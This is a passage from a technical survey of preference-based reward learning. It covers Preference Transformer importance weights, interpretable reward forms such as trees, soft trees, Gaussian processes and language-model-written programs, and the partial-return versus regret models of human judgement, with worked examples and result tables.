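$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t^A\,\hat r_t^A - \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t^B\,\hat r_t^B\Big).$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the segment's steps up to $t$, while the importance weight $w_t$ depends on the entire segment, so a step can get more weight because of what happens after it. If the rewards are memoryless and every weight is 1, the model reduces to the usual Bradley–Terry model for summed rewards.

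Both quantities come from a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It processes the segment in two stages:

1. The first stage turns each step into a vector $x_t$ that also contains information about the earlier steps, but not the later ones.
2. The second stage computes three things from each $x_t$: a query vector $q_t$, a key vector $k_t$ and a single number, which is the reward $\hat r_t$. It compares every query with every key and turns the results into shares that add up to 1. The importance weight of step $t$ is the average share it receives:

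$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{H}\exp(q_i^\top k_j)}.$$

The importance weights therefore add up to 1, and a segment's score is a weighted average of its step rewards. For example, a four-minute segment with one hard brake might have step rewards of −0.2, −0.2, −1.0 and −0.2. With equal weights of 0.25, its score is −0.4. If the minute with the brake has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the score is −0.76.

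### Experiments with human labels

Kim and colleagues themselves compared three-second clips, giving between 100 and 1,000 answers per dataset. They fitted three kinds of reward to the same answers and used each one to train agents on recorded behaviour. The memoryless reward was a small neural network, and the recurrent one followed the third design of Early and colleagues. In the AntMaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. In the locomotion tasks, robots hop or walk, and in the robot-arm tasks, an arm lifts a cube or moves a can.

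The last column of the table comes from *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023), which repeated the locomotion and robot-arm experiments with the same human answers and a more carefully tuned memoryless network. Each entry is an average over four datasets, and higher is better.

| Tasks | True task reward | Memoryless | Recurrent | Preference Transformer | Memoryless, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
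| AntMaze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | not tested |
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 87.8 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 79.7 |

In the original experiments, the transformer was far ahead on AntMaze but only slightly ahead on the robot arm. After retuning, the memoryless network scored higher than the transformer on five of the eight datasets. Part of the improvement came from also training on shorter pieces cut from each clip, which doesn't work for rewards that depend on the whole history. On one hopping dataset, the memoryless network's score rose from 12 to 70, so much of the original gap there came from how the network was trained.

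The large AntMaze gap may also depend on the setup. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected answers from crowdworkers on six AntMaze datasets. Agents trained on four learned rewards, some memoryless and some based on transformers, averaged about 56 to 59, compared with 57 for those trained on the task reward. These averages are not directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, who used only four datasets, but they show no large advantage for the transformer.

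Even if the transformer's advantage is real, it does not prove that people judge by history. Kim and colleagues also generated answers automatically by adding up the task reward over each clip. These answers do not depend on history and weigh every step equally, yet the transformer still scored 50.0 on AntMaze, against 26.3 for the memoryless network. They suggest that the transformer uses history to produce rewards that are easier to learn from. Better evidence comes from double backflips, a task that clearly needs memory because the reward has to keep track of the number of rotations. After 300 human answers, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do them when trained with the transformer, but not with a memoryless reward.

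Results on another benchmark, Meta-World, are mixed. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the memoryless network with the transformer on eight of its robot-arm tasks. They avoided the benchmark that includes AntMaze and the locomotion tasks because agents can score well on it even with incorrect rewards. With 100 answers, the average success rate was 45% for the memoryless network and 43% for the transformer. With 200, the rates were 42% and 50%. The gap was larger on some individual tasks. With 100 answers, the transformer's success rate was 53% at pulling a handle, compared with 30% for the memoryless network, and 58% at pulling a lever, compared with 98%.

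### What happens to the importance weights

Kim and colleagues drop the importance weights when training the agent and use only the step rewards $\hat r_t$. The agent therefore maximises something other than the score fitted to people's answers. Agents trained on two models can differ greatly even if both models predict the same answers.

Suppose all clips last four minutes and both models give a smooth minute a reward of −0.2. The first model gives a minute with a hard brake a reward of −1.0 and weights it seven times as heavily as a smooth one. The second gives it −2.44 and weights all minutes equally.

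| Clip | Score in the first model | Score in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| No hard brakes | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| One hard brake | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| Two hard brakes | −0.90 | −1.32 |

If no clip contains more than one hard brake, the two models predict the same answers. But an agent trained on the first model's step rewards would accept up to 4 extra minutes to avoid a hard brake, and one trained on the second model's would accept about 11. Clips with two hard brakes would distinguish the models, so the designer should include some.

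The reward at each step can depend on the last 100 steps, but the agent receives only the current state. Kim and colleagues added the previous step's predicted reward to the agent's input, and the average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 on AntMaze and from 83.7 to 76.9 on locomotion. They suspect that the training algorithm's settings suited only agents without memory. A single number also captures little of what happened over 100 steps. Early and colleagues instead gave the agent the reward model's whole hidden state and found that it helped.

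### Do importance weights explain a judgement?

Kim and colleagues plot the importance weights for two AntMaze clips. In one, the weight rises sharply when the robot turns right towards the goal, and in the other when it flips over. Their videos show similar patterns. Turning towards the goal and flipping over are plausible reasons for a person's choice, but there are several ways to misread such a spike.

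The example with two models shows that a moment can affect the score through its weight or its reward, and it may not be possible to tell which from the answers. In the second model every weight is 0.25, but the hard brake still makes the clip worse. A large weight on an ordinary moment changes nothing. If all four minutes score −0.2, the average is −0.2 whatever the weights are. It is therefore safer to judge a step by how much the score changes when it is left out than by its weight alone.

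A spike may also appear at a different step from the event that caused it. Each $\hat r_t$ and $w_t$ is computed from a vector that contains information about earlier steps, so a hard brake in minute two can produce a large weight in minute three. Gao, Shi and colleagues consider the transformer's weights difficult to interpret because the only training signal is which clip was preferred. When they plotted the transformer's step rewards for a robot closing a box, the curve varied more than a memoryless network's but still differed substantially from the true reward.

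Researchers could test directly whether a heavily weighted moment explains a person's choice by cutting it out of the clip and asking the same person to compare the clips again. If the choice stays the same, the weight does not explain it.

### Other ways to decide which moments matter

Zhang and Kashima (2023), in *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning*, learn a weight for each state and make it part of the reward:

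$$R(s) = f_w(s)\;\theta^\top f_e(s).$$

Here $f_e(s)$ is a list of features computed by a neural network, $\theta$ is a list of feature weights, and $f_w(s)$ is the state's importance. Two penalties push most importance values towards zero and the values of neighbouring states towards each other. The reward has no memory because the importance depends only on the state. The agent trains on the complete product. On nine of 17 datasets with simulated judges, agents trained this way scored higher than those trained with an ordinary summed reward.

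The researchers examined the state that the method rated most important in each of 60 clips from BeamRider, a game about shooting enemy spacecraft. They judged about 75% of these states critical, for example because an enemy was approaching or the player's ship had just been destroyed. A third of the remaining states showed only a flickering screen. The screen also flickers when a ship explodes, so the network had probably assigned importance to the flicker because it accompanies explosions.

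They also removed the highest-ranked states from expert demonstrations in four locomotion tasks and trained an agent to imitate the rest. In three of the tasks, removing just the top 10% caused a large drop in performance, while removing a random 40% made no difference. This confirms that the states matter for performing the task, but not that anyone's preference depended on them, since a person may reject a clip because of a mistake that appears in no expert demonstration.

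Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, take each step's importance from a different source, a transformer that predicts the next state from the preceding ones. They assume that a person would also notice the steps this transformer relies on most. If $\alpha_t$ is the attention on step $t$ and $\hat G$ is the segment's predicted return, an extra term in the loss pulls the step's reward towards $\alpha_t \hat G$. For a four-step segment with a predicted return of −1.6 and attention of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the targets are −0.16, −0.16, −1.12 and −0.16.

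With simulated judges, this raised the average success rate on Meta-World from 56% to 66% compared with the same algorithm without the extra term. On a window-opening task, the algorithm with the extra term did better with 20% wrong answers than the original did with none. Spreading the return evenly over the steps gave little or no benefit, so the attention contributed something. However, the targets in a segment always have the same sign, which pulls the reward for a good moment in a bad segment below zero, and the preference loss has to correct this. *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2022), an earlier version by the same researchers, pulled the rewards of the most important states upwards, even though an important state can be disastrous. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people may find different states important, and they have not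 yet compared the attention with what people look at.

Gao, Shi and colleagues take the weights from an expert demonstration. For each step in a clip, they find the most similar step in the demonstration and measure the distance $d_t$ to it. The importance weight is

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-d_j/T)},$$

where a smaller $T$ concentrates the weight on the steps most like the expert's. The step reward is an ordinary memoryless network, fitted to the weighted sums. With a single demonstration, the average success rate on the eight Meta-World tasks was 62% with 100 answers and 69% with 200. With 200 answers from real people, the method succeeded 56% of the time at closing a box and 70% at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 19% and 39% for the Preference Transformer, which had no demonstration to learn from.

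These weights measure how closely each step resembles an expert's demonstration, so the step a person noticed most can get a low weight. If the expert never brakes hard, a hard brake is far from every step in the demonstration. Suppose it is 1.4 units farther away than the three smooth minutes in the clip. With $T = 0.7$, the value that worked best in the paper's experiments, the hard brake gets only 4% of the weight, even if it is the sole reason the passenger rejected the clip. To lower the clip's score by the same 0.56 as in the earlier example, the hard brake would need a penalty of about 13 instead of 0.8. The method may work well for training agents, but its weights are not evidence of what the judge noticed.

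### Rewards that depend on what comes next

People usually judge a clip after seeing how it ends, and may credit an action for an outcome that was mostly luck. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a choice between a gamble, which wins 10% of the time and otherwise loses, and a safe action with a neutral result. The example dataset has four comparisons: a win beats the safe result in two, a win beats a loss in one, and the safe result beats a loss in one. The gamble therefore appears five times and wins three times, far above its true 10% rate. A memoryless reward fitted to this data gives the gamble a higher reward than the safe action, although the safe action is better on average.

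Their remedy is to make the reward of each step depend on the steps that follow it, then average over what usually follows:

$$r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid s,a)}\big[\,r(s,a,z)\,\big].$$

A neural network compresses the next several steps into a short code $z$. It also learns from a large set of unlabelled trajectories which codes are likely after each state and action. Suppose gambling has a reward of 1 when a win follows and −1 when a loss follows. The average reward for gambling is 0.2 over the labelled clips but −0.8 over unlabelled trajectories with the true odds, which is lower than the safe action's reward of 0.

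The agent then trains on $r(s,a)$, which depends on neither the past nor the future, so the agent needs no memory. But what usually follows an action in the recordings depends on how the recorded driver behaved. If that driver often braked too late after changing lanes, changing lanes will have a low reward even for a driver who brakes in time. Someone reading the reward could mistake the recorded driver's poor braking for the passenger's dislike of changing lanes.

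## Nonlinear rewards that people can read

A fixed penalty per hard brake can't describe a passenger who minds the first two a little but finds the third almost unbearable. A neural network can, but none of its parameters would show a reader that the penalty jumps at the third brake. Researchers have tried several forms that are more flexible than a weighted sum and easier to read than a network.

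| Form of the reward | What a reader sees | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One weight per feature | Limits, ideal values, and features that change each other's effect |
| Additive | One curve per feature | Features that change each other's effect |
| Tree | Yes-or-no questions that lead to a reward | Smooth trade-offs |
| Gaussian process | A map of scores, if there are only two features | More than a few features |
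| Program | Code | Exact trade-offs, if a language model guessed the numbers |
| Neural network | Thousands of numbers with no individual meaning | Small amounts of data |

### The case for staying linear

Shi and Knox still choose a linear reward. They follow Ng and Russell, who argued that a weighted sum is generally enough because the designer can put the nonlinearity into the features. For this passenger, three features could replace the number of hard brakes: whether the trip had at least one, at least two and at least three. With weights of −0.8, −0.8 and −4.0, the third hard brake is as bad as 20 extra minutes. Logistic regression fits these weights as easily as before, and the loss is still convex.

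Linearity also makes it easier to choose which questions to ask. In Shi and Knox's method, each answer cuts the space of weights along a plane, which happens only if the reward is linear. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume a linear reward in EARS so their algorithm can select its own questions.

However, the designer has to suspect in advance that the third brake matters. With 30 features and ten possible limits on each, there are 300 such conditions, and 43,500 pairs of conditions on two different features. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add that in practice the designer doesn't know whether the true reward is linear in the chosen features, and so needs many more comparisons than the minimum for a truly linear reward.

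### How a reward tree works

An algorithm can search through these conditions automatically by learning a tree. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced the idea. Each question in the tree compares one feature with a threshold, and each sequence of answers ends at a leaf, which holds a reward. For the passenger, the first question could be whether the car brakes hard in the current minute. If it doesn't, the reward is −0.2. If it does, the next question is whether the car has already braked hard at least twice on this trip. The reward is −1.0 if it hasn't and −4.2 if it has.

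Every step of a trajectory falls into exactly one leaf, so the return is

$$R(\tau) = \sum_l n_l\, r_l,$$

where $n_l$ is the number of steps in leaf $l$ and $r_l$ is that leaf's reward. A reward tree is therefore a linear reward whose features are the numbers of steps in each leaf, and the algorithm has to find the leaves as well as their rewards.

Gradient descent can't do this directly. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes no prediction at all, so there is no slope to follow. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, split the problem into four stages:

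1. The algorithm gives each trajectory $i$ an estimated return $g_i$, choosing the values that best fit the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. It then rescales them so that they all have the same sign and their standard deviation equals the average trajectory length.
2. It spreads each trajectory's estimated return evenly over its steps. The reward of a leaf is the average share of all the steps in that leaf.
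3. It grows the tree from a single leaf. At each round, it tries every feature and every threshold halfway between two neighbouring observed values, and adds the split that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted. It stops when no single split helps or the tree reaches a size limit.
4. It prunes the tree by removing one split at a time, always the one whose removal causes the fewest errors. Of all the trees along the way, it keeps the one with the lowest total of errors plus a small penalty per leaf.

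If trajectory $i$ has $T_i$ steps, of which $n_{il}$ are in leaf $l$, the leaf's reward is

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,(g_i/T_i)}{\sum_i n_{il}}.$$

Suppose a leaf contains four steps from one flight, two from a second and three from a third. Each flight has 20 steps, and their estimated returns are −10, −30 and −20. Dividing each return equally among its flight's steps gives −0.5, −1.5 and −1.0 per step. The leaf's reward is the mean over its nine steps, (4 × −0.5 + 2 × −1.5 + 3 × −1.0) / 9 ≈ −0.89.

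Bewley and Lecue found this even spreading more robust than several cleverer methods, but it distorts the size of the rewards. For example, under the passenger's original weights, a smooth ten-minute trip has a true return of −2.0, and a ten-minute trip with two hard brakes has a true return of −3.6. Spreading these returns evenly gives −0.20 and −0.36 per minute. The leaf for minutes with a hard brake gets −0.36. The leaf for smooth minutes averages ten minutes from the first trip and eight from the second, which gives −0.27. The two leaves differ by only 0.09, although a hard brake actually lowers the reward by 0.8.

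The tree still predicts the right choice between the two trips, which is all the third stage checks. But the distortion varies between features. If a noisy engine ran throughout one trip and not at all during another, the leaf rewards would show its full effect. The ratio between two leaf rewards is therefore an unreliable exchange rate, because it understates the importance of brief events relative to lasting conditions.

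### Experiments with simulated aircraft

Bewley and colleagues tested the method on three simulated jet-flying tasks. In Follow, the jet has to turn round and join another jet on a straight path. In Chase, it has to keep an erratically turning jet in view, and in Land, it has to approach a runway. The reward could depend on any of 30 features. For each task, a simulated judge that never made mistakes answered 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights. The flights came from an agent using the current reward, and the algorithm grew a new tree after each flight because continuing from the old tree had tended to preserve poor early splits.

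The table shows each method's median regret ratio over ten runs. A ratio of 0 means an agent with the learned reward flew as well as one with the true reward, and 1 means it flew as badly as a random one. The last column uses Bewley and Lecue's splitting rule, which makes the estimated returns within each leaf as similar as possible rather than minimising the number of wrong predictions.

| Task | True reward | Neural network | Tree, split by errors | Tree, split by similarity |
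|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Linear, three terms | .000 | .120 | .284 |
| Chase | Four terms, one a sharp altitude limit | −.030 | .040 | .126 |
| Land | Many terms, several with sharp limits | .014 | .050 | .062 |

The trees had about 20 leaves. The better kind of tree had 4 to 12 percentage points more regret than a network. A negative ratio means the agent did better with the learned reward than with the true one, perhaps because the learned reward guided it better along the way.

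Trees trailed networks most on Follow, where the true reward is simplest. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees may catch up with networks as the true reward becomes less linear, though they say three tasks are not enough to establish this. The experiments didn't include a linear model, which could have represented the Follow reward exactly with three weights.

On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the judge's choices better than the networks did, yet agents flew better with the networks. A reward's accuracy on comparisons therefore only imperfectly predicts how well an agent will perform with it. Both kinds of reward still worked well with a quarter of the data, and with up to about 20% wrong answers. The gap between them narrowed in most of these conditions.

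### Reading the Chase tree

The best Chase tree has 17 leaves. The true reward in this task is

$$r = -\big(|d - 20| + 10\,e + 5\,\rho + 100\cdot[\text{altitude} < 50]\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the other jet, $e$ is the angle between the jet's nose and the direction of the other jet, $\rho$ is the roll angle, and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The tree correctly gives a low reward below the altitude limit of 50, and agents that used the tree broke the limit on only eight of 500 flights. But the tree does not capture the ideal distance of 20. Its lowest distance threshold is 43.3, so no question separates a distance of 20 from a near collision. Bewley and colleagues suspect that the data contained too few comparisons between close flights. Someone who read the tree without knowing the true reward might conclude that the judge doesn't care how close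 the jets get. The tree also uses some features that are not in the true reward, such as how fast the jets approach each other.

A reader can trace any leaf's reward back to the judge's answers that produced it. The leaf for flying below the limit contains 30 steps from four flights. To find out why its reward is so much lower than the neighbouring leaf's, Bewley and colleagues looked up every comparison between a flight that visited one leaf and a flight that visited the other. In all 49, the judge preferred the flight that stayed above the limit. Each comparison involves one of the same four low flights, so the 49 results are not independent evidence.

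The same method exposed a mistake in one leaf, which has a high reward even though the other jet is more than 73 units away. The leaf contains a single step, from the eighth-best flight in the data. Spreading credit evenly across that flight's steps gave this one credit for the rest of the flight.

### Trees fitted to human answers

*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) presents the method as a way to capture the judgement of fast jet pilots. A reward tree could score a trainee's flight and explain the score, or show where two instructors disagree. But the simulated judge made all the flight comparisons, and no pilots or other experts made any. Engineers with experience in aerospace simulation helped to define the 30 features. The regret ratios are the same as in the 2022 paper, so they are not a replication.

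The evidence from people comes from Bewley and Lecue's earlier work on simpler tasks, in which 62 participants answered questions about recorded trajectories. Each task used roughly 600 answers, which a person can give in about an hour. Agents trained on the resulting trees learned to land a spacecraft and balance a pendulum almost as well as agents trained with a simulated judge, but they failed to cross a maze to reach food or drive a car to a goal.

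In the recordings, the car always started facing right, and most of the successful drives went straight ahead. The car tree therefore penalised leaving a narrow strip around the starting line, and some agents stayed in the strip even when the goal was behind them. The researchers could read this rule and the exact limits of the strip from the tree, whereas with a network they would have seen only that the agents drove badly.

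In another experiment, one person judged an agent's behaviour while it was still learning. The first reward tree for the spacecraft gave a high reward for being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. The researchers then collected the same number of answers over more of the training. The new tree penalised fast descents, and the agent landed softly.

### Trees with soft questions

All these trees need features that someone has already defined. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, use trees that can learn directly from images. Each question has a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. An input $x$ goes left with probability $\sigma(\beta(w^\top x + b))$, and the reward is an average over all the leaves,

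$$r(x) = \sum_l P_l(x)\, r_l,$$

where $P_l(x)$ is the probability of reaching leaf $l$. Small changes in $w$ and $b$ now change the reward smoothly, so gradient descent can fit the entire tree to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

After training, one can use either the probability-weighted average of the leaf rewards or the reward of the most likely leaf. If an input reaches a leaf with reward 0 with probability 0.8 and a leaf with reward −1 with probability 0.2, the average is −0.2 and the most likely leaf gives 0. Only the most likely leaf's reward follows from a short list of answers that a person can check.

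The table compares both outputs with a neural network. In the first two tasks, an agent moves around a grid of handwritten digits and earns the value of each digit it visits. Scores for these tasks are percentages of the best possible return. The other two tasks are Atari games, with scores averaged over the middle half of ten runs. For the trees, each Atari entry is the better result from two ways of training.

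| Task | Neural network | Tree, average of leaves | Tree, most likely leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 3 | 99.5% | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| Digits 0 to 9 | 97.7% | 97.3% | 92.9% |
| Breakout | 48.9 | 29.3 | 16.6 |
| Beam Rider | 254.9 | 94.9 | 64.1 |

Making the reward readable reduced performance only slightly on the grids but greatly on the Atari games, especially with the more readable output. Kalra and Brown suspect that rewards from single leaves give the agent too little guidance. The results also varied widely between runs. On Breakout, one version of the tree had a higher plain average than the network because a few of its runs scored very high.

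The trees were more useful for finding faults. In one experiment, a simulated judge preferred behaviour in which a cart kept a pole upright and stayed within a stretch of track. The training data came from random behaviour, in which the pole fell long before the cart reached the edge. The fitted tree had three questions, and its reward depended almost entirely on the angle of the pole. Agents trained on it scored at least 190 out of 200 from the usual starting position, so their scores did not reveal the fault. When the cart started at the edge of the track, they scored below 10. Agents trained on a network reward also failed there, scoring about 21, while agents trained on the true reward scored 172. The researchers could see the fault in the tree without training an agent, but had to train and test one to find it in the network.

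Something similar happened with Beam Rider, where players shoot enemy ships. The screen flashes yellow both when an enemy explodes and when the player loses a life. The tree gave frames with the flash a reward of zero, even though destroying an enemy is good. Agents trained on the tree and agents trained on the network all hid at one side of the screen and never fired.

### Gaussian processes

A tree divides the space of features into boxes and gives each box a constant reward. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, instead assume only that similar trajectories have similar scores. They write the score as $R(\tau) = f(\Psi(\tau))$, where $\Psi(\tau)$ lists a few features of the whole trajectory, and place a probability distribution over the function $f$. Apart from a correction that fixes the score of one reference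 point at zero, the covariance between the scores of two trajectories is

$$k(\Psi, \Psi') = \exp\big(-\theta\,\lVert \Psi - \Psi' \rVert^2\big).$$

With $\theta = 1$, this is 0.37 for trajectories one unit apart and 0.02 for trajectories two units apart. An answer about one trajectory therefore changes the estimates for nearby trajectories but hardly affects those for distant ones. The result is an estimated score for every possible trajectory and a measure of its uncertainty, which the algorithm uses to choose the questions with the highest information gain.

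The mini-golf study mentioned earlier used this method with ten people. After 15 questions for each type of reward, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of their answers to new questions, compared with 62% for the linear reward. Users rated the Gaussian process's best shot 6.9 out of 9 on average, and the linear reward's 3.4. A Gaussian process trained on random questions was no more accurate than the linear reward, so the choice of questions mattered too. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster at first, but the Gaussian process caught up.

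A Gaussian process has no weights to read. In mini-golf, the only features are the speed and angle of the shot, so one map can show the entire reward and a second can show where the estimate is still uncertain. With more features, a reader can see only slices of the function, and the computation becomes heavy. Bıyık and colleagues therefore assume a small number of features, and a person still has to choose them.

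### Curves and programs

An additive reward gives each feature its own curve:

$$r = f_1(\phi_1) + f_2(\phi_2) + \dots + f_n(\phi_n).$$

A reader can look at each curve separately, however many features there are. The passenger's curve for hard brakes would fall gently twice and then drop steeply. If each curve is a weighted sum of fixed building blocks, such as the three conditions on the number of brakes, logistic regression can fit all the curves together. But the curve for hard brakes can't depend on whether the passenger is holding a hot drink.

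Kolmogorov–Arnold networks extend this idea by adding up one-variable curves and feeding the sums into further curves. With a single layer, they are additive models. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) uses a single-layer network for an agent's policy, and *Generative Learning Enhanced Intelligent Resource Management for Cell-Free Delay Deterministic Communications* (2026) fits such networks to known reward values. Neither paper learns a reward from comparisons, and additive rewards fitted to people's preferences still seem rare.

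Research on reward functions written as programs is more active. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write reward functions in Python based on expert demonstrations. The language model writes a set of candidate programs. The method scores each one by how well it separates the expert's states from other states, then gives the language model the better programs together with examples they got wrong. The language model rewrites them, the method keeps the best versions, and the cycle repeats. An agent then trains on the best program, and its behaviour provides new counterexamples.

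On four simulated walking and hopping tasks, agents trained on these programs earned 97%, 83%, 98% and 92% as much as agents trained on the true reward. These figures use the better of two language models for each task. The better of two network-based methods, with 200 demonstrations, reached 93%, 79%, 88% and 101%. Using readable code therefore did not lower performance on three of the tasks and lowered it by about nine percentage points on the fourth, although the search took around 2,000 calls to a language model per task.

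Other methods revise code in response to preferences. In *ICPL* (2024), a language model receives the code of a preferred reward function and a rejected one, along with the values of each component during training, and writes an improved version. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024), a robot has to unlock a door. After feedback that successful attempts should score higher than failed ones, the language model added a large bonus for success, and the robot succeeded much more often. In both methods, the language model picks the numbers in the code, so if a program penalises a hard brake four times as much as a minute of delay, that ratio may be a guess rather than an estimate from the person's answers.

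Opinions differ on how readable such programs are. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists interpretable code among the benefits of having language models write rewards. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) objects that the rewards produced by Eureka, a well-known system of this kind, are useful but lack interpretability and clear structure. Code can be as hard to follow as any other formula, and a reader who understands every line may still not know which term dominates in practice.

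*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another option, which is to transform a finished reward function into one that is easier to understand, for example because it is zero in most states or changes smoothly.

### When a tree is too large to read

Trees quickly become unreadable when preferences involve smooth trade-offs. Suppose the reward falls by 1 for each unit of some feature, the feature ranges from 0 to 100, and errors of up to 5 are acceptable. Each leaf gives one value to everything inside it, so the true reward can vary by at most 10 within a leaf, and the tree needs 10 leaves. If the reward is the sum of two such features, the tree needs 400 leaves, and with three it needs 27,000, while a linear reward needs only one weight per feature.

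The Follow tree did reasonably well with far fewer leaves, because an agent needs only a roughly correct ranking of the situations it meets. But a reader who wants to know how the judge trades distance against alignment would learn more from the three weights. When a preference has a sharp limit, such as the altitude rule in Chase, a tree shows that limit directly.

People can still understand single predictions from a large tree. If the tree is balanced and has 1,024 leaves, each reward depends on the answers to only ten questions, which may be enough to show a trainee pilot why a particular flight scored badly. But a safety inspector who has to make sure that the tree never rewards flying too low would need to check every leaf, although a computer could do that search.

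The number of leaves is also a crude measure of readability. People can follow the Chase tree because each question concerns a named quantity such as altitude. Kalra and Brown's tree for the digits 0 to 9 is only four questions deep, but each question concerns a pattern of pixels, and they found it hard to interpret. In these studies, the researchers who built the trees also interpreted them. A fairer test would be to give outsiders a tree and ask them to predict which of two new flights it scores higher.

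Pruning makes a tree easier to read but can remove real preferences. A limit that rarely applies may affect so few comparisons that a leaf for it improves the fit by less than the penalty for the extra leaf. A short tree is therefore better evidence that the person cares about the features it includes than that they don't care about the ones it leaves out.

Kalra and Brown suggest, as future work, training the agent on a network and fitting a small tree to that network for people to read. This might avoid the drawback, but the tree would describe the agent's objective only approximately. Their soft trees have the same problem when an agent trains on the average of all the leaves while a person reads only the most likely one. In both cases, the places to check first are those where the two rewards disagree most, because the agent may learn to exploit the part of its reward that the reader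 can't see.

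## Whether the fitted function is a reward or an advantage

Readers usually take each number in a fitted reward function to show how much the person giving preferences likes or dislikes something. This is correct if people compare segments by adding up the rewards in them. If people instead compare how good the decisions were, the function fitted to the same answers is an advantage function, and its numbers show how good each decision was.

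### Partial return and regret

Most methods assume that people compare segments by their partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within a segment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead compare segments by their regret, which measures how far a segment's decisions fall short of the best ones.

Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return available from state $s$. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment with $H$ steps is

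$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t + V^*(s_H)\Big].$$

The bracket adds the rewards collected during the segment to the best return still available at its end. Regret is zero if every decision was optimal and positive otherwise.

Suppose an agent moves along a row of cells towards a goal at the right-hand end and receives a reward of −1 for each step. The best possible return from a cell five steps from the goal is −5. The table compares two segments that start from that cell, with each cell numbered by its distance from the goal.

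| Segment | Partial return | Best return from its end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 → 4 → 3 | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| 5 → 6 → 7 | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

A person who compares partial returns is indifferent between these segments. With the logistic formula of the Bradley–Terry model, a person who compares regret prefers the first with probability $\sigma(4) \approx 0.98$. Knox and colleagues give another example, in which one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't yet hit and the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, but most people would probably prefer the second.

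When outcomes depend on chance, regret is computed from the decision rather than its result. It is then the sum of $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ over the steps, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is again the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and then acting optimally. Each term is the negative of the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other.

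The two models make the same predictions about complete trajectories that start in the same state, if actions have predictable results. The passenger's trips A and B therefore still differ by 0.4 if they connect the same two places. The choice of model matters for short clips, which end before the consequences of the actions in them are visible.

### What people compare

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van gets a reward of 50 for reaching its destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Each move has a reward of −1, or −2 on brick, and some cells hold a coin worth 1 or a roadblock worth −1.

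The researchers recruited 143 people online, taught them these rewards as amounts of money and let them practise driving the van. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, mostly three steps long. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. They excluded 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

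The table shows how well each model predicted held-out answers. The last column converts the average loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to a person's actual answer.

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start, partial return and end | 0.55 | 58% |

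Regret predicted the answers only slightly better. The model in the last row has a separate weight for each of the three terms in the regret formula. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 on the value of the end state and −0.53 on the value of the start state. These weights would be 1 and −1 under the regret model, and both zero under the partial-return model. The participants therefore gave the end state nearly as much weight as it has in the regret model, but gave the start state only about half as much.

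The researchers also fitted reward functions to these answers. With training sets of roughly 20 to 90 answers, assuming regret led to near-optimal driving more often than assuming partial return. With about 180 or more, both assumptions always led to near-optimal driving, although regret usually did slightly better. These results include answers to a second round of questions, which the researchers designed to help the partial-return learner. With only the first round, that learner's policies were worse than random driving.

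### Reading an advantage as a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, examined what happens if people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. Both models have the form

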